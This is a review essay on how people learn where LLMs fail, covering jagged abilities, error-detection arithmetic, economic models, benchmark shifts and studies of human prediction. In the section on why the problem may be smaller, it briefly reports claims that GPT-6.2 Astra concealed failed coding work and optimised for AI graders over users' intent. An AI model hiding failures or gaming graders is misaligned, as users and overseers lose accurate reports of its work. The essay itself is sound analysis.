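Someone indifferent to risk would bid 27 cents if they expected a 54 per cent chance of success, and 21 cents if they expected 42 per cent. The people who made those bids had seen the tool succeed nine times out of ten and five times out of ten, respectively, so their bids differed much less than the tool's record did. One likely reason is that participants had to write their own instructions in the second part and may have doubted their ability to do so.

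Anthis and colleagues propose that reactions to jaggedness depend on how well a system's abilities match what people already expect, and on how clearly people can see what those abilities are. Nobody is confused that a calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic but cannot hold a conversation. If they are right, uneven abilities need not be a problem as long as people can learn what they are. But their experiment used average bids to measure willingness to use the tool, so it did not directly test whether people had learned which diagrams the tool would get wrong. Other experiments have asked people to predict whether an LLM would answer particular questions correctly.

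### Human likeness as a source of false expectations

People using a system that talks will naturally draw on what they know about other people, whose abilities tend to go together. A person who can explain a contract in clear English can usually also count its clauses. Fluent language is therefore reasonable evidence of general competence in a person, but much weaker evidence in an LLM, which may write equally well whether it is right or wrong. Critics of database interfaces were already worried about this in 1990, when few programs could keep up a conversation for long.

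Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026) argue in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* that people base their mental models of AI on ordinary machines and human colleagues, and that both mislead them. The machine model leads people to expect consistent behaviour, and the colleague model leads them to expect human patterns of strength and weakness.

Dismissive ideas about LLMs can mislead people too. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) discusses popular theories that treat LLMs as minds or as "just autocomplete". Lin advises asking which tasks a system performs reliably, without taking its fluent style as evidence of beliefs or desires. People who think of an LLM as a mind may trust it with too much, while those who think of it as autocomplete may never try it on a hard problem it could solve, especially if the product also gives it a search engine or a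 calculator.

Public messages can lead people to see LLMs as more humanlike. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. The videos were each under five minutes long and had the same narrator, introduction and basic account of how LLMs learn from data. They differed in whether they presented LLMs as machines with internal mechanisms, as tools for particular tasks, or as potential companions.

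Participants then rated how much LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. Those who had seen the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos affected trust and general feelings about LLMs, but not the ratings of mental capacities. The team found the same pattern nine months later with 604 people.

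Participants answered right after the video, so some may have repeated what they heard, and the ratings cannot show how long the effect lasts. The ratings are also more about LLMs' minds than about the tasks LLMs can do. A person can believe that an LLM has intentions and still judge correctly that it will get a tax calculation wrong.

The second experiment was more relevant to the question of competence because participants also used LLM answers to look up facts. Those who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. This result and the apparently conflicting one from the cover-letter experiment may both be right, since the videos, tasks and errors all differed. In that experiment, participants who were told how the LLM works had more errors in their finished letters. The machine video seems to have made people more alert to a fault they could see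 on the page. A person can reject an answer that contradicts itself without knowing which questions the LLM usually gets wrong.

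## Theoretical arguments about which boundaries can be learned

Players learned where Marvin went wrong because the game immediately penalized them for every mistake they accepted. Outside a game, people often never find out that an answer was wrong, and their requests vary far more than Marvin's objects did. Simple arithmetic shows how much these differences matter and what kind of competence boundary a person could hope to learn.

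### Acceptance and correctness

A program can compute the boundary of a grammar, as NLMENU did before every menu choice. Thompson and colleagues could therefore say that the queries a user could build exactly defined NLMENU's coverage. Users who cannot see the rules can still learn from rejections, because each one shows that a particular sentence is outside the boundary.

Whether an answer is right depends on the world as well as on the sentence, so nobody can work it out from a set of rules. This was already true of PLANES, which misprocessed far more requests than it rejected. An LLM accepts any input, so the boundary that matters to its users is between right and wrong answers, which can look the same.

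Some tasks give the user a way to check the answer. A programmer can run the code an LLM has written, and a crossword answer has to fit the squares. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, and then they can check the reply only by doing much of the work themselves.

A silent failure also misleads the user more than missing evidence would, because the user counts it as a success. Suppose an LLM gets 30 of every 100 tax questions wrong and a user notices 10 of the errors. The user will estimate the error rate at about 10 per cent, and further experience will make them more confident of that figure. If the other 20 errors all concern foreign pensions, the user will conclude that the LLM is good at foreign pensions. A system that rejected the same 30 questions would have shown the user how often it failed and on which topics.

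### How many answers a person would have to check

Even a user who checks every answer needs a great many of them to establish that errors are rare. Suppose a system gets each answer wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability of *n* right answers in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent sure that the error rate is no higher than 1 per cent, a user needs a run so long that a system with a 1 per cent error rate would produce it no more than 5 per cent of the time:

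0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The user therefore needs 299 right answers in a row. For small error rates, the required run is about 3/*p*, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*.

| Error rate to rule out | Right answers needed in a row |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A system with a true error rate of 1 per cent will usually fail this test, since only one user in 20 would get right answers to all of their first 299 questions. A user who allows for one error needs 473 answers. These figures assume that the user catches every error. Someone who notices only half of them needs about 600 apparent successes, and someone who notices one in ten needs about 3,000.

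All this work yields a single overall rate, which doesn't show where the errors are. How hard they are to locate depends on the rule that separates the tasks the system can do from those it cannot. Suppose a person can describe each task by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the document is long, whether it contains a table and whether the question involves dates. These features have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If the system may succeed or fail on any combination regardless of how it does on the others, the results for 1,023 of them reveal nothing about the last. A person would have to try all 1,024, and if tasks arrived at random, it would take about 7,700 tasks on average for every combination to come up.

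If success depends on only one of the ten features, there are 20 possible rules, because each feature could be the one that matters and could help or hurt. The result of any one task rules out ten of them. With well-chosen tasks, the person can cut the remaining ten to five, then three, then two, then one, so five tasks are enough. Even if tasks arrive at random, nine will identify the rule more than 95 per cent of the time.

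The number of things an LLM can be asked to do therefore does not by itself prevent people from learning its limits. A short rule can cover a huge range of tasks, which is why Marvin's simpler error boundaries were easier to learn. But people can learn a rule only if they are considering the feature it depends on. If an LLM's success depends on something users cannot see, such as how often a subject appeared in its training text, its errors may follow a simple rule and still look random to them.

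The calculation also assumes that each combination always succeeds or always fails. If each has its own error rate, a user who wants to show that every rate is below 1 per cent needs 299 right answers for each combination, or 306,176 in all.

### An economic model of jaggedness

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models an AI with an uneven boundary and a user who cannot see it. Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The right answer to each task is a number that drifts randomly along the line, so two answers tend to differ more the further apart their tasks are. The AI has the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between by drawing a straight line between each pair of neighboring points.

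If a task lies at distance *a* from the known point on its left and *b* from the one on its right, the expected squared error of the AI's answer is *ab*/(*a* + *b*). The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. In a gap of length 8, the error is 2 in the middle and 0.875 one unit from either end. The average error over a gap is one-sixth of the gap's length.

Users know how good the AI is overall, perhaps from a benchmark, but they do not know where the gaps are. A perfect answer is worth 1 to them, doing without the AI is worth 0, and an answer with expected squared error *v* is worth 1 − *v*/*q*. Here *q* is the user's tolerance for error, which is high when mistakes do little harm and low when they do a lot. A user who cannot see the gaps must use the AI either for everything or for nothing.

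Gans illustrates the consequences with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person walking across spends 80 per cent of the distance on the long spans, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If they can tolerate an average of no more than 6 metres, they should stay off the bridge. When known points are scattered completely at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap.

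A tolerance of 6 metres corresponds to *q* = 1. At that tolerance, using the whole bridge is worth 1 − 6.8/6, or about −0.13, to the walker. A walker who could see the pylons and used only the short spans would gain 0.2 × (1 − 2/6), or about +0.13, and could gain a little more by also using the first 1.2 metres at each end of the long spans. The same AI is thus worth using only for a person who knows its boundary.

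A better AI has more known points. If their number doubles, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres. The user is no worse off on any task, but the longer spans still make up 80 per cent of the distance. Gans concludes that scale improves average quality without reducing relative jaggedness, and suggests this is one reason surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise.

A benchmark can hide the difference between a useful improvement and a nearly useless one. If the developer adds one pylon in the middle of each 8-metre span, the average span a walker experiences falls from 6.8 metres to 3.6. If the extra pylon goes in the middle of each 2-metre span instead, the average falls only to 6.6 metres. A benchmark that counted every span once would give an average of 3.3 metres in both cases.

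Users don't start with a map of the AI's gaps, so Gans also considers how they might learn one. The user tries the AI on a task, checks the result against the truth and gets a noisy measurement of the AI's error on that task. They assume that similar tasks have similar error rates, and they always test next where they are least sure. Once learning is under way, their greatest remaining uncertainty after *t* tests is at most proportional to γ/*t*, where γ is the most a user could learn about the map from *t* tests. γ grows faster when reliability varies sharply from one task to the next, or when tasks can differ in many independent ways, which Gans calls dimensions.

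The number of tests needed can rise steeply with the number of dimensions. For one rough type of map, and ignoring slowly changing terms, the limit on uncertainty falls in proportion to *t* raised to the power −1/(*d* + 1), where *t* is the number of tests and *d* is the number of dimensions. Halving the limit therefore takes four times as many tests with one dimension and 2,048 times as many with ten.

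Gans calls this result a "speed limit on mastery", but the theorem guarantees that uncertainty falls at least this fast and does not prove that people cannot learn faster. It therefore supports the claim that learning is slow only to the extent that people actually learn at about the guaranteed rate. The result is also too optimistic in assuming that learners check every test against the truth, so silent failures never mislead them, and that they test the tasks they trust least, which people with real work to do will rarely choose.

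Cautious users face a further problem, which Gans calls the abstention trap. Suppose an update makes the AI reliable on a group of tasks that a user has learned to avoid. Because the user no longer tries those tasks, they get no evidence of the improvement and no benefit from it until they try again. The user now has a false negative expectation that was once correct. Users do notice improvements to tasks close to their usual work, and these can encourage them to try tasks a little further from it.

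The trap arises in the model even though Gans assumes that updates never worsen performance on any task. Bansal and colleagues had found that real updates can worsen it, so users have good reason to be careful after an update.

The model uses no data from users or actual AI systems, and its conclusions depend on its simplifications. LLM tasks do not lie on a line, and many have answers that are right or wrong rather than numerically close. The finding that relative jaggedness never changes follows from assuming that scale adds known points at random. A developer who found and filled the longest gaps first would make the AI both better and more even, and Gans treats this as a separate kind of investment. The model does establish that a user can fail to know where an AI's boundary lies, however accurately they know its average quality.

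### A boundary that moves

The boundary may move before a user has finished learning it. ARC-AGI-3, a test of small interactive games, is an extreme case. The games have no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the test came out in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026), the organisation behind it, reported scores of 100 per cent for humans and 0.26 per cent for frontier AI. The Decoder added that people with no prior knowledge had solved all 135 games.

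By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's November results for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on an adapted one. In March, it would have been correct to believe that AI systems could not handle an unfamiliar game without instructions, but by September that belief would have been a false negative expectation.

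On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. Allowing more reasoning did not always raise the score on the standard setup, where GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2 per cent with reasoning effort set to "none", 17.5 per cent at "low" and 62.7 per cent at "max". On the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every level.

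A competence boundary therefore depends on the setup as well as the model. A model may fail because of a setting, and a person using a finished product may not know which settings it uses. ARC-AGI-3 probably exaggerates how fast the boundary moves in ordinary work, because ARC Prize designed it to measure what people could do and AI could not. An average score also doesn't show whether the model lost any abilities as the boundary moved.

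Users would struggle to keep up even with slower change. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covered the release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after ARC Prize published its results for GPT-6 Astra. To check 299 answers in that time, a person would have to check four a day, all on the kind of task they cared about. They would then have to decide how much of this evidence still applied to the new version.

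### Reasons the problem may be smaller

These arguments are strongest when errors are scattered across everything a person might ask, but errors may instead fall into groups that people can recognise in advance. Somebody else can then find the groups and teach them to users, and trials of such teaching have had some success in finding them. Suppose an LLM makes 100 errors in 1,000 tasks, and 80 of them are among 100 tasks that involve comparing two tables. A user who knows this and avoids table comparisons faces 20 errors in the other 900 tasks, which cuts the error rate from 10 per cent to 2.2 per cent. The user also gives up the 20 table comparisons that the LLM would have got right. For this to work, the user must be able to recognise the group from the request alone, before seeing a plausible answer.

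Most people also need to learn only the part of the boundary near their own work. If six of the ten features never change in an accountant's job, the accountant has 16 combinations to learn instead of 1,024. Gans similarly expects users to learn quickly when their work follows stable templates and slowly when it is open-ended. Experienced users can therefore find a few dependable uses without understanding the LLM as a whole, which is probably the best reason for optimism about them. There is less reason for optimism about someone who asks an LLM an unfamiliar legal or medical question, because they have no earlier attempts to go on. People who stay close to what works are also the most likely to fall into the abstention trap.

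A third possibility is that accuracy will rise until the boundary hardly matters. Gans's model supports this. When a user's tolerance for error equals the AI's average error, using the AI for everything is worth 0, and using it with full knowledge of the local error is worth 0.34. If the AI's coverage then triples, the two values become 0.67 and 0.68, so knowing where the AI fails adds only about 0.01, even though relative jaggedness has not changed. But this holds only if people keep giving the AI the same kind of work. If they start using it where mistakes do three times as much harm, knowing where it fails matters as much as it did before.

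Higher accuracy would also help less if the remaining errors were harder to notice. Suppose an LLM gets 10 per cent of answers wrong and the user catches 80 per cent of those errors, leaving two unnoticed errors in every 100 answers. If the error rate fell to 5 per cent but the user caught only 40 per cent of the errors, three would go unnoticed, more than with the less accurate LLM. At an error rate of 1 per cent, even a user who caught no errors would miss only one in every 100 answers, which is still fewer than the original two.

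As errors become rarer, it can make sense for people to check less and so catch a smaller share of them. If a check costs £1 and an undetected error costs £50, checking is worthwhile only when more than 2 per cent of answers are wrong. A user who checked every answer when the error rate was 10 per cent should stop checking when it falls to 1 per cent. This saves money overall, but some wrong answers now get through, and the user no longer collects the evidence that would show where those errors are or whether an update has made them more common. Rising accuracy can therefore make the boundary harder to learn, even as it reduces the harm from not knowing it.

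The errors that remain may also be more convincing, since users and developers are likely to find the obvious ones first. There is little evidence on this. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a report that the model concealed failed coding work twice as often when OpenAI tested it, but does not establish what it was compared with. Mowshowitz describes the same model as able to solve extremely hard problems and good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, but poor at working out what the user wanted. Both accounts suggest that a more capable model can fail in ways that are easy to miss, but neither measures how often people miss these failures. A direct test would give people the same work with assistants that err at different rates, then measure the share of errors people catch.

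## Experiments on how people predict an LLM's performance

People can't test an LLM on everything they might ask it, so they try a few questions, see which answers are right, and guess how it will do on the rest. Researchers have compared these guesses with what models get right. Most of these models are from GPT-4's generation or earlier, so the error rates below are out of date, but how people predict one answer from another has probably changed less.

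### How a better model can do worse in use

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, describe how people predict an LLM's performance with a "human generalization function". The function takes a question, a model's answer to it and a second question, and returns a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that the model will answer the second question correctly.

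These beliefs matter because people use them to decide what to ask. A benchmark fixes its questions in advance. If *p*(*x*) is the share of the test given to question *x*, and *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is 1 when model *f* answers it correctly and 0 when it does not, the model's score is the sum of *p*(*x*)*t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) over all the questions. Vafa and colleagues replace *p*(*x*) with *h*(*x* | *f*), the share of question *x* among the questions people choose to give that model:

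performance in use = Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

Improving a model changes which answers are right, but it can also change what people ask.

In their example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user might correctly conclude that the first model is good only for arithmetic, and wrongly conclude that the second can do any mathematics. With 100 questions of each kind, the user would give the first model only the arithmetic and get all 100 right. They would give the second model all 300 questions and get 200 right, or 67 per cent, although it is at least as good as the first on every question.

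The second model gave this user 100 extra right answers and 100 wrong ones, so the user is worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is possible for almost any pair of models where one is at least as good as the other on every question. In the proof, hypothetical people give the better model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right. The proof therefore doesn't show how often reversals happen, which depends on how real people generalize.

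### What one answer tells people about another

In an online survey, respondents estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and covered subjects from law and medicine to logic puzzles. Each respondent judged 15 pairs of questions, which typically took 12 minutes.

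In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most answers to one question did not change anyone's beliefs about the other. The team therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and used more of those pairs in later rounds. As a result, changes in belief are much more common in the final set of 18,972 judgements than they would be for random pairs.

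Leaving a belief unchanged is often sensible, since a correct answer about a television sitcom is poor evidence about arithmetic. But it also means people learn about a model slowly, because each answer is evidence about only a small group of related questions. After a few successes, they still don't know most of the model's limits.

Whether people changed their minds was fairly predictable. Given one pair of questions that changed beliefs and one that did not, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81 per cent of the time. A simpler method that used only whether the first answer was right managed 60 per cent. Wrong answers had more effect than right ones. Across randomly chosen pairs, BERT predicted an average probability of change of 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. One respondent explained a change by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy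 question".

These regular inferences were sometimes wrong. Respondents who saw a right answer to a puzzle about footballers swapping positions became more confident that an almost identical puzzle would also be answered correctly. Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, solved the first puzzle but failed the second.

In a small follow-up on school chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues mixed answers from LLMs with answers from 15 people and did not tell respondents which were which. When respondents were confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if it came from a person. They were presumably reasoning in the same way about both, and that reasoning worked better for predicting people.

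More information from a model may not make people much better at predicting its answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without its explanations of earlier answers. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

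### When mistakes are costly

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well their results matched people's expectations. If a person believes with probability *b* that a model will answer correctly, the model earns *b* points when it is right and α(1 − *b*) points when it is wrong. A larger α gives more weight to doubting answers that turn out to be wrong, and corresponds to a more cautious person. That person uses the model only when their confidence is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50 per cent when α = 1 and 99 per cent when α = 99. The team divided each total by the highest possible total, so all scores fall between 0 and 1. Four of the eight models scored as follows.

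| Confidence threshold | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50 and 90 per cent thresholds and the worst at 99 per cent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence, and that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose for them.

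The figures are better evidence that people could not tell which questions GPT-4 would fail than that they would have been safer with Alpaca. At the 99 per cent threshold, all eight scores lie between 0.379 and 0.392. The team calculated them from 500 sampled pairs of questions, using BERT's estimates of what people would believe. The scoring method also hides GPT-4's main advantage, which is that it got fewer questions wrong. At this threshold, nearly all of a model's score comes from people's average doubt about the questions it got wrong, and dividing by the highest possible total cancels out the number of those questions. People would have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60 per cent chance of correctly answering the questions each got wrong, with the figure for GPT-4 one or two points higher. Someone who trusted the two equally would still meet fewer errors with GPT-4.

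### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that such misjudgements come from what they call human projection. People assume that whatever is hard for a person is hard for an AI, and then judge the AI as they would judge a person.

Suppose, for example, that strong students solve 90 per cent of easy problems and 50 per cent of hard ones, while weak students solve 50 per cent of easy problems and 10 per cent of hard ones. A teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak, then watches the student attempt one problem.

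| Result | Probability that the student is strong |
|---|---|
| Fails an easy problem | 17% |
| Fails a hard problem | 36% |
| Solves an easy problem | 64% |
| Solves a hard problem | 83% |

The teacher is right to be more worried by a failure on an easy problem and more impressed by a success on a hard one. But if an AI's chance of success is unrelated to how hard people find a problem, failing one that people find easy is no worse a sign than failing one they find hard.

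Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version of August 2023) solved 82 per cent of them and failed about as often on the problems people found easy as on the hardest ones.

They then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Participants attempted each problem themselves first, so they had some idea of how hard it was. On average, they gave ChatGPT about a 90 per cent chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65 per cent chance of solving the hardest. They overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

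Participants next saw the result of one more problem, either easy or hard, and revised a prediction about another. As in the teacher's case, they lost more confidence after a failure if the problem was easy and gained more after a success if it was hard. Difficulty had a much weaker effect after failures. For each additional point of difficulty on a 100-point scale, a success raised the prediction by a further 0.164 percentage points, while a failure lowered it by 0.076 points less. The easy and hard problems were about 80 points apart for successes and 68 for failures, so a success raised the prediction by about 13 percentage points more if the problem was hard, and a failure lowered it by only about 5 points more if the problem was easy.

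A field experiment found a similar reaction to strange mistakes. Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website, matches each question to an answer from a stock that staff have checked, so it typically errs by giving a good answer to the wrong question. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 people, mostly parents or expectant parents, three useful replies from real conversations and then two useless ones. Some participants saw useless replies that were understandable, such as advice on where in the car to install a car seat when someone had asked which one to buy. Others saw replies that made less sense, such as a discussion of baby food brands. A separate group of parents had rated both kinds as equally useless.

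The odder replies reduced people's estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80 per cent more than the understandable ones did. Afterwards, 39 per cent of those who had seen the odder replies chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 per cent of those who had seen the understandable ones. Few people in either group used Dewey in the next three weeks (1.3 and 3.3 per cent, or about 6 and 15 people).

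Dreyfuss and Raux regard the extra loss of trust as a mistake, because parents rated most of Dewey's answers as very useful. They studied only one chatbot, so they could not test whether chatbots that make stranger errors also tend to be less accurate overall. If such chatbots do tend to be less accurate, some extra caution would be reasonable.

### Whether human difficulty is a useful guide

Other evidence suggests that projection is not a bad strategy. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, up to GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. It estimated how hard people would expect each item to be, using measures such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. Models got fewer items right as expected difficulty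 rose, and the correlations were high in almost every case.

The two results differ mainly because the tasks differed. Zhou and colleagues compared items of the same kind over a huge range, with sums from one digit to 100 digits. A longer sum has more steps, and a person or a model can make a mistake at each one. The school problems covered a narrower range of difficulty and many topics, and adults often fail such problems because they have forgotten the method, which is less likely to be a problem for an LLM. Human difficulty is therefore probably a fair guide to whether a model is more likely to fail a long sum than a short one, but it is a poor guide to whether a model that can do algebra can also do fractions.

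Even within one kind of task, the models made mistakes on items that people considered very simple, and the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 came mostly on medium and hard items. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues describe a user who has seen a model add 50-digit numbers and is baffled when it fails on "Add 3913 and 92", though "3913 + 92 =" works. The wording of a request can still determine whether it succeeds, as it did with MASQUE.

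The team sorted responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant, meaning that the model declined to answer or produced something that was not an answer. Avoidance was common in the early models but had almost disappeared in GPT-4, replaced partly by correct answers and partly by plausible wrong ones. Suppose an old model gets 40 questions right and 20 wrong and avoids 40, while a new one gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The new model answers more questions correctly, but only 60 per cent of its answers are right, compared with 67 per cent of the old model's.

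Much of the early avoidance consisted of irrelevant text rather than prudent refusals. Users could still see that the model had failed, but they had more trouble spotting the errors that replaced this avoidance. In a second study, participants checking the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could recognize as difficult. The only questions on which they missed few errors were easy sums and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check.

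Zhou and colleagues left out models that use outside tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. A model that uses a calculator should not fail to add 3913 and 92, so these error rates are a poor guide to current products.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

Several of the same researchers later looked for a better predictor than how difficult people find a question. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out that an average score gives little information about individual questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a well-known mathematics competition, but that figure does not help users decide which problems to trust it with.

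Their method rates each task on 18 scales, most of which measure how much it demands of a particular ability or field of knowledge, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's beliefs. A rating of 0 means the task does not need the ability, and 5 or above means it needs a great deal of it. An LLM does the rating using written criteria, because the 16,108 questions in the test collection required 289,944 separate judgements. The model under test then answers the questions, and its level on each scale is the demand at which it succeeds half the time.

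To predict a result, one compares the two sets of ratings. In a simplified example with four abilities, a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because it falls short on the second ability, and its strength in the third does not make up for this. In practice, the team trained a separate program to predict results from the task's ratings. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, puts the accuracy at about 88 per cent for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. How impressive this is depends on how often the models succeed, because always predicting success would be 80 per cent accurate for a model that got 80 per cent of the questions right.

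This is good evidence that an LLM's errors are not random and that a program can predict many of them before the LLM answers, but it doesn't show that users can. Few people could rate their own request on 18 scales, and some of the scales concern things they cannot see or would not think to consider. One measures how unusual the task is, since a model may succeed on a familiar question only because it saw something similar in training. Another measures the volume of work. A model that gets each simple sum right 97 per cent of the time has only a 74 per cent chance (0.97¹⁰) of getting ten in a row right, though no single sum is harder. The method would be more useful to the public if a product ran it in the background and warned people when a request was likely to fail.

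### Why easy errors did not put people off

If people project human difficulty onto AI, errors on easy tasks should make them less willing to use it than errors on hard tasks do. Anthis and colleagues expected this, partly because of Dreyfuss and Raux's results. But in Anthis and colleagues' preregistered diagram experiment, only the number of errors people had seen clearly affected their bids. Bids differed by a cent or two depending on whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.161).

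The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, people's estimate of ChatGPT's chance of success fell about 5 percentage points more after it failed an easy task than after it failed a hard one. With a reward of 50 cents, that difference should lower a bid by about 2.5 cents. Anthis and colleagues planned a sample large enough to detect differences of about 5 cents, so they could easily have missed an effect of this size.

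Their participants also saw ten attempts instead of one. Those who saw the tool fail on the simplest diagrams also saw it succeed on the most complex, and someone who projects human difficulty onto the tool would find those successes impressive. In the teacher's example, a student who solves only one of the two problems has a 50 per cent chance of being strong, whichever one it is. More generally, in the simplest standard model of test scores, the estimate of ability depends only on the number of right answers on a given test. Someone who judged the diagram tool this way would bid the same in both conditions, even while projecting human difficulty onto it.

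Other results also showed traces of projection. For example, people's general expectations of AI fell more after errors on simple diagrams than after errors on complex ones. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five errors on simple diagrams bid less than those who had seen five on complex ones. Anthis and colleagues found this difference only in an exploratory analysis, so it needs a fresh test, but people who know less about AI could plausibly rely more on what they know about people.

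*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) also found that people's ratings of an AI depended more on whether it failed than on how hard the task was. Participants rated a system that had to spot people near railway tracks. Missing a barely visible person lowered its rating by about 30 points, and missing someone a human would have spotted easily lowered it by only about 12 more.

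### What people learn from more examples

Vafa and colleagues showed their respondents one answer before each prediction, and Anthis and colleagues showed theirs ten. In a further experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 117 people much more practice. Each made 60 decisions about whether to hand a mathematics problem to an AI or to a randomly chosen person, and saw after each one whether it had succeeded. Problems with a blue border were at primary and lower-secondary level, and people solved 78 per cent of them. Those with a green border were mostly at high-school level, and people solved 23 per cent. The AI solved 66 per cent of each kind, so the best policy was to give it only the green-bordered problems.

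Half the participants interacted with an AI named "Morgan", which had a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The others had a "black box". At the end, each participant chose who would attempt ten more problems of each colour.

| Final choice | Morgan | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI for green problems only (best) | 55% | 73% |
| AI for both colours | 34% | 15% |

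The AI's human appearance seems to have encouraged people to assume that if it was better at hard problems, it must be better at easy ones too. The black box also lowered people's initial expectations, but the difference in overuse remained when Dreyfuss and Raux accounted for this. The evidence that the black box led to better choices is weaker, because an earlier round with 309 people found the same reduction in overuse but no increase in how often they made the best choice. This was apparently because many participants misjudged which colour people found harder, so the researchers labelled the colours by school level and ran the round shown here.

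More than half of the people who dealt with Morgan still found the best policy. According to Dreyfuss and Raux's theory, someone who fully projected human difficulty onto the AI would never settle on that policy, so most of these people either projected only partly or learned not to. The incentive to find it was also small, since someone who used the AI for everything would solve an average of 13.2 of the final 20 problems, compared with 14.4 under the best policy. Someone who never used the AI would solve only 10.1, so excessive distrust would lower the score more than excessive trust.

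*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be closely related even after seeing evidence to the contrary, and never fully learned its separate strengths and weaknesses.

The 60 decisions also made the boundary unusually easy to learn. Coloured borders divided the problems into the two groups that mattered, which ordinary users would have to work out for themselves, and participants always found out whether an answer was right. The session was designed to take about 15 minutes. Someone who uses an LLM at work for several months will see far more than 60 answers, on subjects they know better than a survey respondent knows benchmark questions. They may well learn more than any of these participants did, but nobody will tell them which answers are right, and the model may change while they are still learning what it can do.

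## Observation of people using assistants and LLMs

Evidence about everyday use comes mostly from interviews and conversation logs. In interviews, people can explain what they believe about an assistant, but they have to rely on memory to describe what they did with it. Logs record exactly what users asked for, though researchers have to guess what those users expected to happen.

### Voice assistants

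*Like Having a Really Bad PA* (Luger and Sellen, 2016) reports interviews with 14 regular users of the voice assistants Siri (Apple), Google Now and Cortana (Microsoft), held between November 2014 and February 2015. All but one had started by playing with the assistant, for example by asking it for jokes. They then tried more useful tasks. If the assistant repeatedly failed at an important task, usually between two and six times, they made up their minds about it. One woman gave Siri the benefit of the doubt at first, then decided "no, you're always going to be rubbish". After failures at harder tasks, people often kept using the assistant for very basic ones, such as setting reminders. One man stopped asking Siri to book cinema tickets and used it only for tasks he expected it to do reliably.

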